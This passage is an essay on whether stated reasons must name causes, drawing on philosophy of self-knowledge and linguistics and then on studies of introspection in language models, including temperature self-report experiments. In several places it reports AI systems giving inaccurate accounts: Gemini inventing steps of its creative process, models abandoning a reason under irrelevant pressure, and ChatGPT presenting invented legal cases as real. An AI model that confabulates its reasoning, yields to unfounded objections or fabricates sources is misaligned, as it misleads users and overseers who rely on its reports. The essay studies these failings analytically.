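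The bread experiment would be easier to adapt to grammar. Researchers could insert "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" in the model's output and ask whether it had meant to write that. It would presumably answer no. They could then repeat the trial, altering the activations for "keys" to carry a singular subject without changing the text. If the model now answered yes, its answer would depend on what it had been about to write, and not just on rereading a sentence in which "is" is plainly wrong. They could also ask why it had chosen "is". If it pointed to "cabinet" or said that "keys" is singular, it might have invented the reason even though it had correctly reported its intention.

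## Whether a stated reason has to name a cause

If researchers altered a model's activations to make it write "The keys to the cabinet is", and the model then said it chose "is" because "cabinet" is singular, most people would call that reason false. They would be assuming that a true reason has to name what caused the choice. Philosophers have argued about that assumption since the 1950s, mostly as it applies to people.

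A good test case is the writer who called R "the widely used software environment" and explained, "I was writing for statisticians, and they all know R."

### Reasons that cause actions

In the 1950s many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that even the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not present the decision as a cause of the kneeling. They thought a reason explains an action by showing what the person was doing. For example, once we learn that a driver raised an arm to signal a turn, we see the movement as a signal.

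Donald Davidson overturned this consensus in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). He agreed that a reason gives us a new description of an action, but argued that it must do more than this to explain the action. A driver who is about to turn has a good reason to raise an arm, but might raise it only to wave to a friend. The coming turn would make the movement intelligible either way, so saying that the driver raised an arm because of the turn adds a further claim. Davidson saw no better account of that "because" than causation.

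In Davidson's account, a reason combines a favourable attitude towards a kind of action with a belief that the action in question is of that kind. The writer wants to choose articles that suit the readers and believes that these readers know R. But the writer could want and believe these things and still have copied the phrase from other papers. "They all know R" would then be a reason for writing "the", but not the reason the writer wrote it.

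A writer can name the cause of a choice without knowing any laws of psychology, just as someone can see that a rock broke a window without being able to predict which blows break which windows. A cause can also have several descriptions. If a hurricane reported in Tuesday's paper caused a catastrophe reported in Wednesday's, then the event reported on Tuesday caused the event reported on Wednesday, although no law of nature is about newspapers. Similarly, "because 'keys' is plural" and a list of plural-detecting neurons could both describe one cause, so finding the neurons doesn't refute the ordinary reason.

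The main difficulty is that a belief and a wish can cause an action in the wrong way. In an example from Davidson's later work, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought so unnerves the climber that the rope slips. The wish and the belief cause the climber's grip to loosen, but the climber doesn't let go for that reason. Similarly, the thought of expert readers might make our writer so nervous that they copy a sentence that happens to contain "the" from someone else's paper. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for a belief and a wish to cause an action.

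Opponents of the causal view have also questioned whether only a causal account can separate the reason someone acted on from the other reasons they had. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that Davidson and others who hold the causal view have to say that some reasons are motivationally stronger than others, and that their opponents can say so too. This is fair, but strength sounds like a causal notion, so the opponents still have to explain it without mentioning causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal view remains dominant.

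Davidson's account also suggests that speakers often choose an article for no reason. Someone who flips a switch to light a room may unknowingly alert a prowler outside. This is a single action, and the person has a reason for it under the description "turning on the light" but not under the description "alerting the prowler". Similarly, a speaker who tells a guest about "the cooker" has a reason for mentioning it, but may have none for choosing "the". If so, a speaker who later explains the choice of article can be right or wrong about what caused it, but did not have a reason for it.

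### Interpreting oneself

Even if the writer's belief did cause the article, the writer might have no special way of knowing this. Gopnik (1993), in *How we know our minds*, argues that we know our own thoughts in much the same way as we know other people's. Many three-year-olds misreport what they themselves thought a moment ago, and they have similar trouble with what others think. In one test, a child opens a sweet box, finds pencils inside, and then claims to have expected pencils. Children improve at both tasks at about four. If they could perceive their own thoughts directly, we would expect them to get their own right much earlier. Gopnik suggests that adults feel they perceive their thoughts directly because they have become expert at working them out.

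Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, reaches a similar conclusion but thinks that evidence from childhood can't settle the matter. Carruthers accepts that we can introspect sensations, mental images and inner speech, but argues that we always infer our beliefs and decisions, quickly and unconsciously, using the same ability with which we interpret other people. Our writer might silently "hear" the words "they all know R" and take them to express the belief behind the article. Carruthers relies heavily on evidence that people often confabulate. A confabulated reason doesn't feel any different to the person giving it, so feeling that we know our reasons directly is not good evidence that we do.

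But normal adults attribute mental states to themselves easily and, in general, accurately, and *Reading Ones Own Mind* points out that any theory has to explain this. It proposes that people use one mechanism to detect their own mental states and another to reason about them. This fits the writer's case, since they might reliably detect their belief that statisticians know R and then reason badly about whether it led them to choose "the".

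In Morris and colleagues' study of choices between homes, participants described their own preferences better than observers who had seen all their choices. A simple version of self-interpretation also has difficulty explaining this result. Carruthers could reply that the participants had more evidence to interpret, including their inner speech. That may be true, but unless someone can specify this extra evidence in advance, the same reply could be given to any result.

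### Looking at the world

In *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), Alex Byrne proposes a way for people to know their own beliefs without inner perception or self-interpretation. Singh and colleagues summarise it as answering "do I believe p?" by considering whether p is true. If someone asks our writer "Do you believe that statisticians know R?", the writer will think about statisticians, not about the writer's own mind. Byrne states this as a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p.

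The rule is almost certain to give the right result, even if the writer is wrong about statisticians, because anyone who follows it must first conclude that p, and to conclude that p is to believe it. It looks like a bad inference only because many things are true that one doesn't believe. The rule also gives the writer a kind of privileged access to their own beliefs, since a colleague can't find out what the writer believes just by asking how many statisticians use R.

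But knowing what one believes is different from knowing which belief produced a word. If the writer uses the same method to answer "Why did you write 'the'?", they will look for facts that favour "the" and soon find that statisticians know R, whether or not this influenced the choice. Byrne's method is therefore a good explanation of how the writer knows the belief, and perhaps also of how sincere people come up with sensible but ungrounded reasons.

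### Standing behind a reason

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopper's own list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. Anscombe argues that people who say what they are doing, and why, are usually more like the shopper, in that they aren't observing themselves and recording the result.

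Richard Moran develops this line of thought in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). A patient might accept her therapist's evidence that she feels betrayed by her family, yet be unable to say so as an expression of how she sees things. She then knows about the attitude from evidence, as the therapist does. Similarly, a linguist who had read all of our writer's work might prove that the writer copies "the" from other papers. The writer could accept this as a fact about themselves, but it wouldn't help them defend using the word.

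When the writer says "they all know R", the writer is defending the choice of "the". A colleague can object that half the readers are biologists, and the writer then has to answer the objection or change "the" to "a". It would be odd to reply that the remark only reported a mental event. People usually want this kind of defence when they ask each other for reasons, and the causal view on its own leaves it out.

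However, "Why did you write 'the'?" is also a question about the past. People in the choice blindness experiments also took a stand when they defended a photograph they had rejected. Their reasons were often intelligible, and they might have kept defending them, but that didn't make the reasons true of the original choice. Anscombe also holds that the question doesn't apply if the person can sincerely answer "I wasn't aware I was doing that", which many speakers could say of their use of articles.

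### Where judgements about sentences come from

Linguists have a similar dispute about judgements themselves. "I don't want to go to the cinema" is fine, but "I don't want going to the cinema" sounds wrong, although its meaning is clear. In *Why Do Humans Have Linguistic Intuition?*, Scott-Phillips uses this pair to illustrate linguistic intuition, an immediate and involuntary sense that a sentence is acceptable or not.

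On the traditional view, a speaker's competence produces these intuitions directly. Chomsky wrote that speakers have an "intuitive sense of grammaticalness". The best argument for this view is that people who can't state a rule still react at once to sentences they have never heard, and mostly agree with one another. These reactions are hard to explain unless they come from the knowledge people use to speak.

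In *Ignorance of Language* (2006), Michael Devitt argues that intuitions are ordinary judgements that people make quickly, drawing on experience and whatever theory they have picked up. A fossil hunter can glance at a white fragment in a rock and say "jawbone" without being able to explain how they know. On this view, speakers notice what it is like to say or understand a sentence and then classify the sentence. Devitt points out that people can use a rule without getting any information about it. For example, the visual system lets us see a cube without giving us opinions about how it computes depth.

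If theory and experience improve these judgements, linguists should make them best. Jennifer Culbertson and Steven Gross tested this in 2009 and found that people with minimal experience of such tasks agreed with one another much more than people with none, but that further training in linguistics made no difference. This counts against Devitt's preference for linguists, though it suggests that people have to learn what they are being asked to judge.

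Devitt also has to explain why "I don't want going" feels wrong before anyone classifies it. If the language system produces that feeling, his view is close to the competence view. Gross has since defended a version of that view in which the system only has to produce an error signal, not a verdict such as "ungrammatical".

Scott-Phillips rejects the assumption, which both sides usually share, that intuitions are about grammar. Listeners automatically assume that anything said to them is worth the effort of interpreting it. On this account, a sentence feels wrong if it logically cannot meet that expectation, much as a drawing of an impossible object feels wrong because nothing could have that shape. Scott-Phillips argues that there is no obvious reason why a separate sense of grammaticality would have evolved. If this account is correct, a speaker who says "It sounds wrong because it's ungrammatical"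 would usually be right that the sentence is ungrammatical but wrong that this causes the feeling.

Devitt's view fits Jack Greenberg, the builder who rejected "anymore" but used it, because Greenberg could have been judging by a general idea of how people speak. On the competence view, something must have overridden or hidden the output of his competence. That view better explains snap reactions to sentences nobody has discussed. There is no obvious reason why all judgements should come from one source.

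The prompted answers of large models also look like Devitt's ordinary judgements, since they are often right when the models assign a higher probability to the wrong sentence. The signal that Wang and colleagues found in models' activations could be an error signal. If altering it changed the models' answers, the competence view would have a counterpart in models too.

### Two definitions of introspection for models

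Researchers and philosophers have extended these disputes to language models. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose what they call a lightweight definition of introspection. A model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. These conditions are close to the minimum for a faithful and grounded report. They allow the causal process to run through the model's own output, and say that this matches accounts of human introspection in which people apply their understanding of other minds to themselves.

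Comșa and Shanahan first asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, including that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not have done. They concluded that it was imitating human writers rather than introspecting.

They then tried something that has no human equivalent to imitate. The sampling temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each word. If $P(w)$ is the probability the model gives to a word, the software picks the word with probability

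$$P_T(w) = \frac{P(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v P(v)^{1/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature and the sum covers all possible words. In the textbook example "So long and thanks for", a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and lowers that of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. At 1.5, "all" falls to 0.38 and "that" rises to 0.12, so the text becomes less predictable.

When asked directly for its temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro mostly answered that it had none, and sometimes answered as if the question were about body heat. It did better when it first wrote a sentence about elephants. At a low temperature it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described this as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high temperature it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love, and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan count this as minimal introspection, because the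 temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the answer. They gave these examples as illustrations and did not measure how often the model was right.

Siyuan Song, Harvey Lederman, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald object to this definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. If the person reads it and says "I have a fever", the report is accurate and the fever caused it, but nobody would call this introspection. On their stricter definition, a model introspects only if its process for getting information about its internal states is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

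### The temperature experiment

They tested the thermometer objection with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now old models. They asked each model to write a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to judge its own temperature. They ran each combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, which makes 567 trials per model.

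The models nearly always answered "HIGH" after writing a crazy sentence and "LOW" after writing a factual one, whatever the temperature was. Three of the four also answered "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The models were apparently judging how strange the sentence was, which depended much more on the request than on the temperature.

A second study used only the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or lower, or 1.5 or higher. The researchers compared a model's judgement of its own temperature just after writing a sentence with later judgements by the same model or a different one, which was shown the request and the sentence. None of the methods did better than chance, and models judging themselves did no better than other models.

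This is good evidence that the models went by style, but *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* gives only weak evidence about privileged access, because no model could do the task. Half the temperatures were low and half were high, so a model that always answers "HIGH" for crazy sentences and "LOW" for factual ones is right half the time on those two types, whatever else it can detect. Even perfect answers on the remaining third of the sentences would have raised its score to only 67%.

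Temperature is also an unusual thing to ask about, because the software applies it after the network has calculated its probabilities. The network can detect it only from the words that come out. A model might still have an advantage over other models if it could compare those words with the probabilities it had given them, since the others would have given different probabilities. But nothing in these results suggests that the models did this.

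The stricter definition seems closer to what people want from a self-report, because a report is of little use if an outsider could work out the same thing as easily. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) adopts a similar requirement. However, whether a report meets the definition depends heavily on what the outsider is allowed to see. Lederman and Mahowald credit Lindsey with demonstrating privileged access by injecting concepts, since someone who sees only the text can't detect an injection. An outsider who can read the activations might detect it with a simple probe, more reliably than the model does and with fewer resources. The definition doesn't specify whether the resources needed to train that probe should count.

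### Whether anyone is there to report

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects to the lightweight definition for a different reason. Introspection takes time, so the subject who has a state must persist long enough to report it. A language model produces each step of a conversation as a separate event, possibly in a different data centre, and the main connection between the steps is a written record. In people, memories, beliefs and desires cause later ones. Zakharova argues that a written record can't provide the same continuity, just as a detailed diary can't turn a fictional character into a real person.

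Comșa and Shanahan anticipate part of this problem. They note that a model given another model's conversation would continue it as if it had taken part from the start. To limit the problem, they asked for the sentence and the judgement in a single reply.

Zakharova accepts that some people will allow a subject that exists only for a moment, and offers them a second argument. Someone who feels hungry can be wrong about whether the feeling is hunger, but can't sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" The equivalent question does make sense when a model judges temperature from a sentence, because another model might have written the sentence. Zakharova compares the model to someone who rereads their own paragraph about elephants and decides that whoever wrote it was anxious.

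This argument works against the temperature case but is less convincing against self-reports in general. In Lindsey's "bread" experiment, the model's answer depended on more than the text, although the model could still be wrong about authorship, since it accepted an inserted word as its own. People can also defend a choice they didn't make or fail to recognise a sentence they wrote years ago. The immunity that Zakharova describes applies much better to present states such as hunger than to the reasons for yesterday's wording.

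The argument from persistence is harder to assess because it depends on what kind of continuity introspection needs. A person with severe amnesia can still say that they are hungry, which suggests that a report about the present needs very little continuity. A report about why one chose a word needs at least some connection to the choice. In a language model, the activations that attention carries forward from earlier words could provide that connection. They last only for one conversation, but that is long enough if the user asks about the word in the same conversation.

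### Whether a model can take a stand

In Moran's sense, taking a stand on the choice of "the" means treating the reason for it as one's own and accepting that other people may hold one to it. A model can do something like treating the reason as its own. If a current chatbot writes "the widely used software environment" and gives as its reason that statisticians know R, it will probably change "the" to "a" when the user replies that the readers are novelists. Its stated reason then works as a reason should, because the user can tell from it what would count as an objection.

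A model that takes a stand also has to maintain it against bad objections. If it changes the article only because it is told that a professor prefers "a", it has abandoned its reason though no one has rebutted it. The cue experiments show that models often give way like this. Researchers could test a model by sending it relevant and irrelevant objections in equally forceful language and comparing how often each kind changes its answer.

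The second part is harder. When ChatGPT told two New York lawyers that the cases it had invented were real, it could not be held responsible for that claim, and the court fined the lawyers. The model will usually have no memory of the conversation, and it loses nothing if it was wrong. Comșa and Shanahan suggest reading the report about the elephant poem as role play, and a character in a story can commit to a claim without committing the author to it.

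But a commitment may not require an individual mind with a long memory. A company can stand behind a statement because there are people who have to correct it or pay for it if it is wrong. If a developer took responsibility for its model's explanations in this way, users could hold the developer to them. The commitment would then be the developer's, and calling it the model's self-knowledge would be misleading.

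### Evidence and definitions

Each view makes a different kind of finding important, for our writer or for a model in the same position.

| View | A finding that would support it | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A reason must be a cause | Changing only the belief about readers changes the article | Two people differ only in which reason they acted on, with no difference in causes |
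| We interpret ourselves | An observer with the same evidence, including inner speech, explains the choice equally well | The writer still does better than that observer |
| We look at the world | People who change their mind about the readers at once report the new belief | Someone can judge that readers know R but can't say whether they believe it |
| Giving a reason is taking a stand | Objections to the reason make the writer defend or change the article | People give reasons sincerely but treat objections to them as irrelevant |
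| Lightweight introspection | Altering an internal state alters the report by any route, including the text | The report stays the same |
| Introspection with privileged access | A model reports its state better than an equally cheap outsider | The outsider does as well |
| Introspection needs a persisting subject | Something more than the written record links a model's earlier and later states in the right way | A clear case of introspection without such a link |

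Some of these findings would be hard to obtain, because no experimenter can find two people who differ only in the reason they acted on, and no observer can hear the writer's inner speech. In practice, the dispute between the causal view and the view that reasons are commitments is about what we mean by a reason, and experiments can inform it but not settle it.

Davidson's and Moran's accounts also conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest, because they answer different questions. Davidson asks what makes "I wrote 'the' because they know R" true, while Moran asks what the writer does by saying it. In the same sentence, the writer can commit to defending the choice of "the" and make a claim about the past that may be false. An editor will mostly care about the commitment, and a psychologist about the claim.

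Comșa and Shanahan's dispute with the supporters of privileged access is also largely about what to call introspection. Both sides accept that a model can judge its temperature only from what it has written. They would disagree about whether this counts as introspection even if the model were right every time. How accurate such reports are, and whether an outsider could match them, are factual questions that don't depend on the word.

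The dispute over self-interpretation is empirical, and models may offer a better way to study it than people do. Researchers can give a second copy of a model everything the first has written, including reasoning hidden from the user. If the first copy still explains its choice of "the" better, it must be using something other than the text. For an ordinary choice, though, the second copy would compute the same activations from the same words, so researchers would have to alter the first copy's activations for the comparison to be informative.
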